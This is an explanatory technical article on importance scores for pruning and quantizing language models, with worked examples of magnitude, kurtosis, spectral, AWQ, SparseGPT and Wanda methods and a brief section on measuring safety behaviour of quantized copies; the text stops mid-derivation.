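# Perplexity and weight-geometry scores for pruning and quantizing language models

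## What an importance score decides when a model is compressed

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and running the model requires enough memory to hold them. Model compression makes a smaller copy of a trained model, mostly by pruning, which deletes weights, or quantization, which stores them in fewer bits. Both do some damage, and how much depends heavily on which weights they change. An importance score, which some papers call saliency, estimates how much worse a model would perform if an engineer removed a given weight, channel or layer, or stored it in fewer bits.

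### The matrices inside a transformer block

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers. A linear layer computes $Y = XW$, where $X$ contains the input activations and $W$ the weights. For a text of $T$ tokens, each represented by $N$ numbers, $X$ is a $T \times N$ matrix. $W$ is $N \times M$, so the layer outputs $M$ numbers for each token, each a weighted sum of that token's inputs. Each row of $W$ contains the weights that multiply the same input, and is usually called an input channel.

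A language model's linear layers are grouped into repeating units called transformer blocks. Modern models often have 32 to 80 of these blocks, according to *OneComp* (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source compression tool. In LLaMA, Meta's family of downloadable models, each block contains seven large matrices. Four belong to attention, the step that brings in information from earlier tokens. The query and key projections determine how much each earlier token counts, the value projection supplies what it contributes, and the output projection maps the result back to the block's normal width. The other three, called gate, up and down, form the gated MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Gate and up each widen the token's list of numbers. The gate result then passes through a smooth curve and is multiplied element by element with the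 up result, and down narrows the product to the original width. Attention and the MLP each add their result to their input instead of replacing it, and this addition, called the skip connection, matters for pruning.

### Pruning

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of the model, and sparsity is the share of weights removed. Unstructured pruning, the least restricted kind, can remove any individual weight. It does comparatively little harm for a given sparsity, but *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) explains that graphics processors gain little from randomly scattered zeros because they read memory in large, regular chunks.

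A compromise is the 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four consecutive weights must be zero. The file stores only the other two weights and their positions, in the format that *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes. Each position takes two bits, so four 16-bit weights shrink from 64 bits to 36. Nvidia's processors have supported the pattern in hardware since the Ampere generation, and *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that it nearly doubles the speed of large matrix multiplications. But an importance score can then only rank weights within each group of four, and pruning removes two even if all four matter.

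Structured pruning removes larger pieces: rows and columns of a matrix (width pruning), single attention heads, or entire blocks (depth pruning). The skip connection makes it possible to delete an entire block. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) writes a layer as $x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$. If $f_l$ is removed, the input passes unchanged to the next layer, and the dimensions still match.

Pruning tends to hurt a model more than quantization does. Mozaffari compares the best of several methods of each kind on LLaMA-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, using average accuracy on standard question sets. The original model scored 54.61%. It scored 53.63% with its weights stored in 4 bits, a fourfold reduction, and 48.62% after 2:4 pruning, which removes only half the weights.

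### Quantization, with four weights rounded by hand

Quantization keeps every weight but moves it to one of a small set of allowed values, at most 16 of them with 4 bits and 8 with 3 bits. In the common uniform scheme these values are evenly spaced, and the spacing is called the scale, $s$. The converter divides a weight $w$ by $s$, rounds to the nearest whole number $q$ and stores $q$. When the model runs, the software multiplies back and computes with $s \cdot q$. For $b$ bits, the symmetric version in Ichikawa and colleagues' account sets

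$$s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1}-1},$$

which places the largest weight exactly on the last step of the grid. An asymmetric version also stores a zero-point, a whole number that shifts the grid when the weights do not centre on zero.

When the weights 0.20, −0.35, 0.08 and 0.90 are quantized to 3 bits, the stored integers can range from −3 to 3, and the scale is 0.90 / 3 = 0.30.

| Weight | Weight / 0.30 | Stored integer | Value the model uses | Error |
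|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| −0.35 | −1.17 | −1 | −0.30 | +0.05 |
| 0.08 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 | 3.00 | 3 | 0.90 | 0 |

The large weight keeps its exact value, but its size means the other three must be rounded to a coarse grid. If it had been 0.36, the scale would have been 0.12 and no error would have exceeded 0.04. Converters therefore divide each row into short runs and give each run its own scale, rather than using one scale for the whole matrix. The length of a run is called the group size, and 128 is a common choice. Smaller groups fit the weights better but need more scales, which also take up space.

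The procedure in the table is round-to-nearest, the simplest form of quantization. It moves each weight to the closest allowed value and makes no correction afterwards. This keeps the weights close to their originals, but it doesn't necessarily keep the layer's output close. Suppose the four weights are multiplied by the inputs 1, 1, 10 and 1. The exact sum is 1.55, and after rounding it is 0.90. The smallest weight causes the drop, because its error of 0.08 is multiplied by 10 and takes 0.80 off the sum, while the other errors add back 0.15.

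### Bits per weight

At 16 bits, or two bytes, each, 7 billion weights take 14 GB. At exactly 4 bits they would take 3.5 GB, but real files also contain the scales and often keep some matrices at higher precision. A more accurate measure is therefore bits per weight, the average storage per weight with everything included. The converter mlx-lm makes 4-bit copies with groups of 64 weights by default, and Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, puts that format at 4.50 bits per weight. The extra half bit is equivalent to two 16-bit numbers shared among 64 weights. At this average, 7 billion weights take about 3.9 GB. Groups of 32 raise the average to 5.00 bits.

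Another popular format, Q4_K_M, comes from llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. It mixes precisions across matrices and averages 4.84 bits per weight on Llama 2 7B, according to an older edition of the manual for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool, so 7 billion weights need about 4.2 GB. On Llama-3.1-8B, it shrinks the file from 14.96 to 4.58 GiB and speeds up text generation from 29 to 72 tokens per second, according to the current manual. The speed-up comes largely from reduced memory traffic, since the processor has to fetch the weights again for every new token.

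A format's name is not a reliable guide to how many bits it uses per weight. Q2_K, nominally a 2-bit format, averages 3.16 bits per weight on Llama-3.1-8B. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, found that files of a half-billion-parameter model labelled as 2-bit and 3-bit held 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight. The model's rows are 896 weights long and cannot be divided evenly into the format's blocks of 256, so the converter used 4-bit types for most matrices instead. A fair comparison requires the measured bits per weight of each build, where a build is one compressed copy made with a particular method, format and set of calibration texts.

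### Perplexity and calibration data

Engineers usually measure what a build has lost by its perplexity on a reference text. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, given everything before it. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.223 and 2.303. Their average is 1.151, and the exponential of that is the perplexity, 3.16. This is roughly the uncertainty of picking among three equally likely tokens each time, so lower perplexity is better. If a compressed copy gives the last token only 0.05 and leaves the other probabilities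 unchanged, perplexity rises to 3.76.

Perplexity is useful for comparing a model with its own compressed copies, but much less useful for comparing different models. The manual for llama.cpp's *Perplexity* tool says that scores from models with different tokenizers (the component that splits text into tokens) are not directly comparable. It also says that fine-tuning typically raises perplexity even though people rate the answers higher.

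Patodiya measured the perplexity of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, on Wikipedia text. It was 11.5 at 16 bits and 12.1 for the 4-bit build in the official library of Ollama, a program for downloading and running models locally. The library's Q2_K build had a perplexity of 66,391 and solved none of 164 programming tasks.

Patodiya rebuilt that file from the original weights and got the same tensors, byte for byte, so it was not corrupted. It had been made without calibration data, a small set of texts that an engineer runs through the model to see which inputs each layer receives. Patodiya ran 100 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens through the original model and recorded statistics of the activations. llama.cpp then used these statistics to decide which rounding errors to count most heavily when it chose the scales. With the same weights, software version and mix of formats, the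 new Q2_K build had a perplexity of 14.4 and solved 106 tasks. Calibrating on Python code instead gave almost the same perplexity, 14.9, but the build solved 113 tasks. So the choice of calibration text can affect what a build does well even when perplexity on ordinary prose hardly changes. The uncalibrated recipe did leave the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the same model usable, so calibration is not always needed for a working file.

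### Which parts to protect

Engineers use importance scores to choose which parts of a model to protect when compressing it to a fixed memory budget. Protection can mean leaving a weight unpruned, giving a layer more bits, or fitting the quantization scales to some weights at the expense of others.

In *AWQ* (2023), Lin, Tang and colleagues showed how much the choice of importance score can affect a compressed model's quality. They rounded OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, to 3 bits in groups of 128, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then compared three ways of choosing 1% of the channels to keep at 16 bits, each of which added only about 0.13 bits per weight. Perplexity was 24.23 when they chose the channels at random, 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights, and 11.39, close to the original, when they chose those with the largest input activations.

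Mixed precision applies the idea to whole layers, giving different parts of a model different numbers of bits under one total. Ichikawa and colleagues write the choice as an optimization problem. Each layer $l$ gets one configuration $c_l$ from a list of candidates, and a solver looks for the combination that satisfies

$$\min \sum_l \text{err}(l, c_l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_l \text{cost}(l, c_l) \le C^*,$$

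where cost is memory, $C^*$ is the budget and err is the predicted damage. Take two layers of equal size and an average of 4 bits. Suppose the predicted damage to layer A is 8 at 3 bits, 2 at 4 bits and 0.5 at 5 bits, and to layer B it is 1, 0.3 and 0.1. Equal treatment gives a total of 2.3. Five bits for A and three for B give 1.5, so the solver picks that. The arithmetic is trivial, and the result is only as good as the damage figures that go in, which are importance scores. If they measure the wrong kind of damage, the solver will faithfully protect the wrong layer.

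Engineers compute importance scores in three main ways. A weight-geometry score uses only properties of the weights, such as their size, norm, outliers or singular values. An activation-aware score combines the weights with statistics of the inputs they receive when the model runs on calibration data. A perplexity score measures or estimates how much altering one part of the model changes its perplexity (or the logarithm of perplexity).

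### Safety behaviour and the copy that people use

Developers also train chat models in behaviour that matters for safety, such as declining harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Researchers estimate it by sending a fixed list of prompts, such as the 520 harmful instructions of AdvBench, and having people, keyword lists or other models label the replies. A model that declined everything would get a perfect refusal rate, so they also measure over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests, often because these resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 safe prompts for this purpose. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) also tests whether models prefer true answers to common falsehoods and whether they fall back on social stereotypes. A developer may have checked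 all of this on the full-precision model, but people often run a compressed copy instead. According to Kaya, chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command, and people usually check only the copy's capability. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes a common routine in which engineers screen quantized copies on quality first and test safety directly only afterwards, if at all.

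## Scoring weights by their own size and shape

A weight-geometry score requires only the model file, so two people who score the same file get the same numbers. The engineer doesn't have to choose texts or wait for a calibration run.

### Absolute value and norm

The simplest score for a single weight is its absolute value, $|W_{ij}|$. Magnitude pruning ranks a layer's weights by it and sets the smallest to zero until the layer reaches the target sparsity. For a whole input channel, the usual score is the norm of its row,

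$$\lVert W_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j W_{ij}^2},$$

and taking the same sum over every entry gives the Frobenius norm of the matrix. Each of these takes a single pass over the weights.

Ranking weights by size is reasonable when all inputs are typically about equally large. Deleting $W_{ij}$ changes output $j$ by $x_i W_{ij}$, where $x_i$ is the input, so the average squared change is $W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$. With such inputs, $\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$ is about the same for every weight, so ranking weights by size also ranks them by how much deleting them changes the output. But in language models some inputs are far larger than others, and magnitude pruning doesn't account for this.

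Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Size*, removed half the weights of several LLaMA models and measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 16.03 with magnitude pruning, but only to 6.92 with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the norm of its input. Perplexity rose less for the 70B model, from 3.32 to 5.36 with magnitude pruning and to 4.22 with Wanda. Under the 2:4 pattern, the gap on the 7B model was much wider, with a perplexity of 37.77 for magnitude pruning and 12.11 for Wanda.

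In their results for LLaMA-1-13B, magnitude pruning gave a perplexity of 20.21 when it could remove any half of the weights, but 18.36 when it had to remove two of every four. The 2:4 rule only restricts which weights can be removed, so it should have raised perplexity. The improvement suggests that weight sizes in different parts of a layer are not really comparable.

Magnitude pruning is safer at low sparsity. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which magnitude pruning removed 30–50% of a pretrained transformer's weights without retraining before performance collapsed. The LLaMA results suggest that 50% is too much for some models.

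Speed is a fairly weak argument for magnitude pruning. In Das and colleagues' timings, Wanda took 0.26 seconds to compute its scores and remove the weights from LLaMA-7B. Magnitude pruning mainly avoids the calibration run and having to choose texts for it.

### Changing the magnitudes without changing the model

In a gated MLP, an engineer can change the size of many weights without affecting the model's output at all. The MLP computes

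$$\text{MLP}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}},$$

where Swish is the smooth curve and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Each number in the widened list, or hidden unit, has one column of weights in the up-projection and one row in the down-projection. Multiply the column by $c$, and the unit's value becomes $c$ times larger. Divide the row by $c$, and the effect cancels exactly. (PyTorch stores these matrices transposed, so there it is a row of the up-projection and a column of the down-projection.)

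Take an MLP with two inputs, 1 and 2, two hidden units and one output, and rescale unit B with $c = 4$:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-projection weights | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.8, 1.2 |
| Up result | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Gate result after Swish | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Down-projection weight | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Contribution to the output | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

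The output is 1.12 before and after rescaling, and rescaling wouldn't change it for any other input either. Pruning half of the four up-projection weights by magnitude removes unit B's two weights in the original version, and the output drops to 0.40. In the rescaled version it removes unit A's two weights, and the output drops to 0.72. The ranking in the down-projection also flips, because 0.5 is smaller than 0.9 but larger than 0.225. Comparing weights only with others that feed the same output therefore doesn't solve the problem.

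This shows that a model's function does not determine how its weights rank by magnitude. The ranking may still be useful in practice, since nobody picks $c$ at random, and training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages lopsided scales. Measurements on trained models are needed to determine how misleading weight size is.

### Protecting the largest channels

Lin and colleagues made such a measurement in the AWQ paper when they compared ways to choose the protected channels. They used three OPT models, whose original perplexities were 14.62, 10.86 and 10.13.

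| Model and share kept | None kept | Largest weight norm | Random | Largest activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, 1% | 119.00 | 98.55 | 109.38 | 16.91 |
| OPT-1.3B, 3% | 119.00 | 98.08 | 61.49 | 16.68 |
| OPT-6.7B, 1% | 23.54 | 22.37 | 24.23 | 11.39 |
| OPT-6.7B, 3% | 23.54 | 22.45 | 24.22 | 11.36 |
| OPT-13B, 1% | 46.04 | 48.96 | 42.00 | 10.43 |
| OPT-13B, 3% | 46.04 | 54.49 | 39.71 | 10.42 |

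Choosing channels by norm was slightly better than choosing at random on the 6.7B model, but on the 13B model it was worse than random and worse than protecting nothing. Keeping more of the large-norm channels in the 13B model raised perplexity further. Choosing by activation size kept perplexity close to the original on every model. The three models belong to one older family, so the exact numbers may not hold for other models, but the gap is too large to be noise. AWQ itself uses the freedom to rescale by enlarging important channels before rounding, which reduces their rounding error.

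### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that in some models, setting a single weight to zero can raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy on question sets to the level of guessing. Llama-7B has one of these "super weights", as they call them, in the down-projection of an early block. Apple, whose researchers did the work, reports that removing thousands of other outliers from the same model, including some larger ones, does only marginal harm.

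A super weight produces one extremely large activation. Skip connections carry this activation through the later blocks at a constant size, regardless of the prompt. Without it, the model gives much higher probability to stopwords (very common words such as "the") and lower probability to content words.

Yu and colleagues call their search method data-free because it needs no dataset, only one run of the model on any prompt. They look for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the down-projections, and the positions of the spikes give the weight's row and column. Protecting that weight and clipping the other outliers let round-to-nearest quantization work with much larger groups of weights than before.

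Subramanian and colleagues tested whether such weights could be found by size alone. They first zeroed the weights at the published coordinates in five models, between one and six in each, and all five models broke. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. They then zeroed the two largest weights in the down-projections of five other models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Perplexity and accuracy hardly changed, even though the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

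They conclude that the super-weight effect does not apply to all language models. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they did not search the five newer models for activation spikes, and those models may have super weights that are not among their largest weights.

A weight's relative size is more informative than its size alone. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (Ren, Paria and colleagues, 2026) divides the largest absolute weight in each input channel by the channel's median absolute weight and flags ratios of at least 1,000. This rule recovers the published super weights of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B from the weights alone. The check is promising and takes very little compute, but three models from one family are a small sample.

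Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many separate MLPs called experts, show a similar pattern at the level of whole experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a very small set of experts whose removal sharply lowers output quality, especially in mathematical reasoning.

### Outliers, kurtosis and bits per layer

Outliers also matter because they stretch the rounding grid, as the weight of 0.90 did in the earlier example. The standard measure of how extreme a matrix's outliers are is its kurtosis,

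$$k(W) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(w-\mu)^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[(w-\mu)^2]\big)^2},$$

where $w$ runs over the weights and $\mu$ is their mean. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and some authors subtract 3 to get excess kurtosis. A hundred weights, half at 0.1 and half at −0.1, have a kurtosis of 1. Change one of each to 1 and −1, and it jumps to about 23. Like the norm, it takes only a pass or two over the weights.

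*Beyond Outliers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several data-free scores for mixed precision. The half of a model's layers that a score ranked highest got 4 bits and the rest got 2, for an average of 3. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2. At 16 bits, perplexity was 6.24 for Llama-3.1-8B and 6.85 for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Score | What it measures in a layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
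|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | Total squared rounding error | 9.22 | 11.65 |
| EWQ | Entropy of the weights after a softmax | 8.38 | 11.48 |
| ZD | Share of weights more than one standard deviation above the mean (fewer = more sensitive) | 8.42 | 9.23 |
| KurtBoost | Average kurtosis, with priority for layers where it jumps | 7.74 | 9.84 |
| NSDS | Kurtosis combined with the spectrum | 7.25 | 8.61 |

Every version had the same average number of bits, so the differences come from the ranking alone. The most obvious score, total rounding error, did worst on both models. It measures how far the weights move, not how much the movement affects the output. Kurtosis was the best of the four older scores on Llama but did worse than ZD on Qwen.

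NSDS is Zhang and colleagues' own method. They had noticed that some layers with few outliers still suffered badly from rounding, so they added a second score based on singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and its singular values $\sigma_i$ are the strengths of those patterns. The basic form of the second score is

$$\Big(\sum_i \sigma_i\Big)\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

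The exponential works as a count of the patterns the matrix actually uses. Four singular values of 1 give $4 \times 4 = 16$, while one value of 4 and three of 0 give $4 \times 1 = 4$. NSDS also adjusts the singular values to suit the matrix's role. For example, in matrices that write results back, it gives more weight to patterns that strongly affect the choice of the next word. It puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and combines them as $P_1 + P_2 - P_1P_2$, so a layer that scores high on either one ranks high overall.

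Much of the benefit comes from this last step. Removing the rescaling and the combination rule lowered average accuracy by up to 4.08 points, more than removing other components did.

### The spectrum and a layer's share of pruning

The spectrum, the full set of singular values, can also determine how much to prune from each block. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaPruning*, start from the observation that training builds correlations among a matrix's weights, which give the top of its spectrum a long tail. They treat a long tail as a sign that a layer has learned a lot and prune that layer less. The theory behind this rests partly on observed links between such tails and model quality.

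Their score squares the singular values to get eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \le \dots \le \lambda_n$ and fits a power law, $p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$, to the largest $k$ of them. The exponent comes from the Hill estimator,

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\left(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k}\right)},$$

and a lower $\alpha$ means a longer tail. Suppose the tail starts at an eigenvalue of 2. If the three above it are 4, 8 and 16, the logarithms add up to 4.16 and $\alpha$ is 1.72. If they are 2.2, 2.5 and 3, the sum is 0.72 and $\alpha$ is 5.14.

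The method averages $\alpha$ over the matrices in a block and maps this average linearly to a sparsity between two chosen limits. It then multiplies every block's sparsity by the same factor to meet the overall target. For example, with three blocks of equal size, $\alpha$ values of 2, 3 and 5, limits of 60% and 80%, and a target of 70%, the linear map gives sparsities of 60%, 66.7% and 80%, which the final scaling raises to 61.0%, 67.7% and 81.3%.

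Lu and colleagues pruned 70% of LLaMA-7B's weights, testing different ways to divide the pruning among blocks. Within each layer, they chose which weights to remove by magnitude, with Wanda, or with SparseGPT, a data-based method that also adjusts the remaining weights. The unpruned model's WikiText perplexity was 5.68.

| Score that sets each block's sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
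| None (equal sparsity) | 48,419 | 85.77 | 26.30 |
| Frobenius norm | 30,136 | 59.82 | 24.95 |
| Spectral norm (largest singular value) | 48,074 | 246.84 | 29.01 |
| Tail exponent $\alpha$ | 231 | 23.86 | 18.54 |

The shape of the spectrum was a far better guide than its size. One likely reason is that $\alpha$ depends only on ratios. Multiplying a whole up-projection by 10 and dividing the down-projection by 10 changes their squared norms a hundredfold but leaves $\alpha$ the same. Kurtosis is also unchanged. Rescaling a single channel can still change both measures, because it can create an outlier or a new large singular value.

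The table also shows that a weight-only score was not enough for picking individual weights. With the blocks' shares of the pruning set by $\alpha$, picking weights by magnitude still gave a perplexity almost ten times that of Wanda. Using data to divide the pruning among blocks brought no benefit here. OWL, which uses activation outliers to set the shares, reached a perplexity of 24.57 with Wanda, slightly worse than $\alpha$.

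How to use a score like this depends on the kind of compression. Lu and colleagues prune long-tailed layers less, but they found that low-rank approximation, which shrinks a matrix by dropping its smallest singular values, works better when those layers are compressed more. Pruning disturbs the whole spectrum, including the large singular values that low-rank approximation leaves intact.

Computing singular values is the slowest part of these methods and takes far longer than computing a norm, but it needs no data or gradients. The singular vectors may also help. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) traces tokens with extremely large activations to the leading singular vector of a matrix that approximates the model's modules, and uses this to improve quantization.

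### Weight-only scores in 2025 and 2026

Magnitude pruning now often serves as a baseline, as in *ROSE* (2026), a paper on an improved SparseGPT. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) uses magnitude pruning to make pruned models whose perplexity matches that of quantized ones.

Data-free methods remain attractive for quantization, where calibration can be an obstacle. In *Float8@2bits*, Putzky, Genzel and colleagues (2026) point out that developers of instruction-tuned models rarely release their training data and that privacy law can restrict the use of medical or financial records. They also warn that calibration can weaken safety training unpredictably. Their method compresses a 70-billion-weight model in under 10 minutes, whereas calibration can take hours.

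According to the paper, simple data-free methods such as round-to-nearest collapse below 4 bits. Its proposed storage method rounds weights to 8-bit values, adjusts the scales so that a few values become very common, and compresses the result losslessly, much as a zip file does. At an average of 2 bits per weight, a LLaMA-2-7B matrix then has about 35 distinct values instead of 4. Better storage can therefore make up for some of the information about inputs that a data-free method lacks.

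Weight-only scores for layers now compare well with data-based ones. Zhang and colleagues tested NSDS against four scores that use calibration data. NSDS had the best average accuracy on three of four models and came within 0.49 points of the best on the fourth. The calibrated scores were less consistent. LIM, for example, ranked first on Llama-3.1-8B and last on Qwen2.5-7B. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

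Within a layer, a recent method by Ren and colleagues estimates the inputs from the model file. Before attention and before the MLP, a normalization step scales each token's numbers to a standard overall size and multiplies each number by a stored gain, $\gamma_i$. The method uses $\gamma_i^2$ as an estimate of $\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$, the factor that magnitude pruning leaves out. This covers five of a block's seven matrices, and the estimates for the other two are derived from the weights. The method then gives more bits to weights with larger estimated inputs.

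At 4 bits per weight, the method reached a WikiText-2 perplexity of 5.68 on Llama-2-7B and 6.92 on Llama-3-8B, compared with published AWQ figures of 5.8 and 7.1. Its average accuracy on five question sets was about the same as AWQ's on Llama-2-7B and half a point lower on Llama-3-8B. The two methods store weights in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores. The researchers also used WikiText-2 to measure how much damage each bit setting does, although switching to a separate part of the dataset barely changed the result on Llama-3-8B.

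The estimate assumes that the normalized inputs are equally large before the gains scale them. It also depends on how the model is stored. Folding the gains into the matrices that follow leaves every output unchanged but sets every $\gamma_i$ to 1, so the gains no longer distinguish one input from another.

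## Scoring weights together with their inputs

The most direct way to find out how large a layer's inputs are is to measure them. An engineer runs calibration texts through the model, records the inputs $X$ that reach each layer, and looks for compressed weights $\hat W$ that leave the layer's output almost unchanged:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert XW - X\hat W\rVert_F^2.$$

The squared norm adds up the errors over all tokens and outputs.

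Ideally, pruning would choose which weights to delete and find the best new values for the rest at the same time. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) point out in *SparseGPT* that this problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it exactly for a large layer. Practical methods start from the error caused by deleting a single weight.

### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

The usual estimate of that cost dates from 1989, when Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined a weight's importance as the increase in training error that deleting it would cause. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error again would have taken far too long, so they estimated the increase from the slope and curvature of the error around the trained weights. If the weights change by small amounts $\delta w_i$, the error changes by about

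$$\delta E \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i + \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq k} h_{ik}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_k.$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope for weight $i$, and the second derivatives $h_{ik}$ form the Hessian matrix $H$. Once training has converged, the slopes are close to zero and the first sum drops out. Le Cun and colleagues also left out the last sum, which covers interactions between weights, because even their network of about 2,600 parameters had 6.5 million second derivatives. Deleting weight $q$ means $\delta w_q = -w_q$, so the remaining cost is

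$$s_q = \tfrac12 h_{qq} w_q^2.$$

A small weight can matter more than a large one if the error curves steeply as that weight changes. On a network that read handwritten digits, the predicted increase in error was accurate until about 800 parameters, roughly 30% of the total, had been deleted. After that, the terms left out of the prediction became too large to ignore.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the interactions, which were strong in every network they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also changes the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. It looks for the least harmful change that sets weight $q$ to zero:

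$$\min_{\delta w}\ \tfrac12\,\delta w^\top H\,\delta w \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta w_q = -w_q.$$

The standard technique is to add the constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$ and set the derivative of $\tfrac12\delta w^\top H\delta w + \lambda(\delta w_q + w_q)$ to zero. This gives $\delta w = -\lambda H^{-1}e_q$, where $e_q$ has a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. The constraint then requires $\lambda = w_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$, so

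$$\delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}.$$

The left formula gives the correction to all the weights, and the right one gives the increase in loss that remains after it. If $H$ is diagonal, $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ equals $1/h_{qq}$. The increase is then the same as in Optimal Brain Damage, and only the pruned weight changes.

Hassibi and Stork tested the methods on a nine-weight network that computed exclusive-or, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage sometimes deleted a weight the network needed, and further training could not fix the error. Optimal Brain Surgeon always deleted a weight the network could do without.

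### How SparseGPT applies this to a language model

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 49 billion billion entries. *Optimal Brain Compression* (2022), by Frantar, Singh and Alistarh, avoids this by compressing each layer independently and stitching the results together. The error in a linear layer's output is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the formulas above are exact for a single deletion. For one output, the squared error is $\delta w^\top X^\top X\,\delta w$, and deleting weight $q$ costs

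$$\varepsilon_q = \frac{w_q^2}{[(X^\top X)^{-1}]_{qq}}.$$

For example, an output might have three inputs, each with a norm of 1 over the calibration texts. Inputs 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, and input 3 is uncorrelated with both.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cost of deleting it, other weights fixed | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Cost of deleting it, other weights corrected | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

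If the other weights stay fixed, deleting weight 3 adds the least error. If they are adjusted to compensate, deleting weight 1 adds the least, because input 2 carries much of the same information as input 1. The adjustment raises weight 2 from 0.6 to 1.0.

All outputs of a layer share the same $X^\top X$, which depends only on the inputs. But once a method deletes different weights for different outputs, each output needs its own inverse matrix, and a large layer has thousands of outputs. SparseGPT gets around this by handling the input channels in a fixed order:

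1. Run the calibration texts through the model, compute $X^\top X$ for the layer, add a small constant to its diagonal for stability, and invert it.
2. Score the weights in the next 128 input channels with $\varepsilon_q$ and mark the lowest for deletion, up to the target sparsity.
3. Go through those channels one at a time, deleting the marked weights and correcting only the weights in channels that come later.
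4. Move on to the next 128 channels, using the corrected weights.

Since the corrections change only later weights, every output can use the same sequence of inverse matrices. Fewer weights are available to compensate for each error, but the running time grows with the third power of the model's width instead of the fourth. Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B, which has 175 billion weights, in about four hours on one graphics processor.

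### Wanda

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, dropped both the inverse and the corrections. Their method, Wanda, scores the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_i\rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert X_i\rVert_2$ is the norm of that input over all calibration tokens.

They derive it from SparseGPT's score. If the inputs are uncorrelated, in the sense that the products of any two of them add up to zero over the calibration tokens, $X^\top X$ is diagonal with entries $\lVert X_i\rVert_2^2$. Without the stabilising constant, the diagonal entries of its inverse are $1/\lVert X_i\rVert_2^2$, and SparseGPT's score becomes

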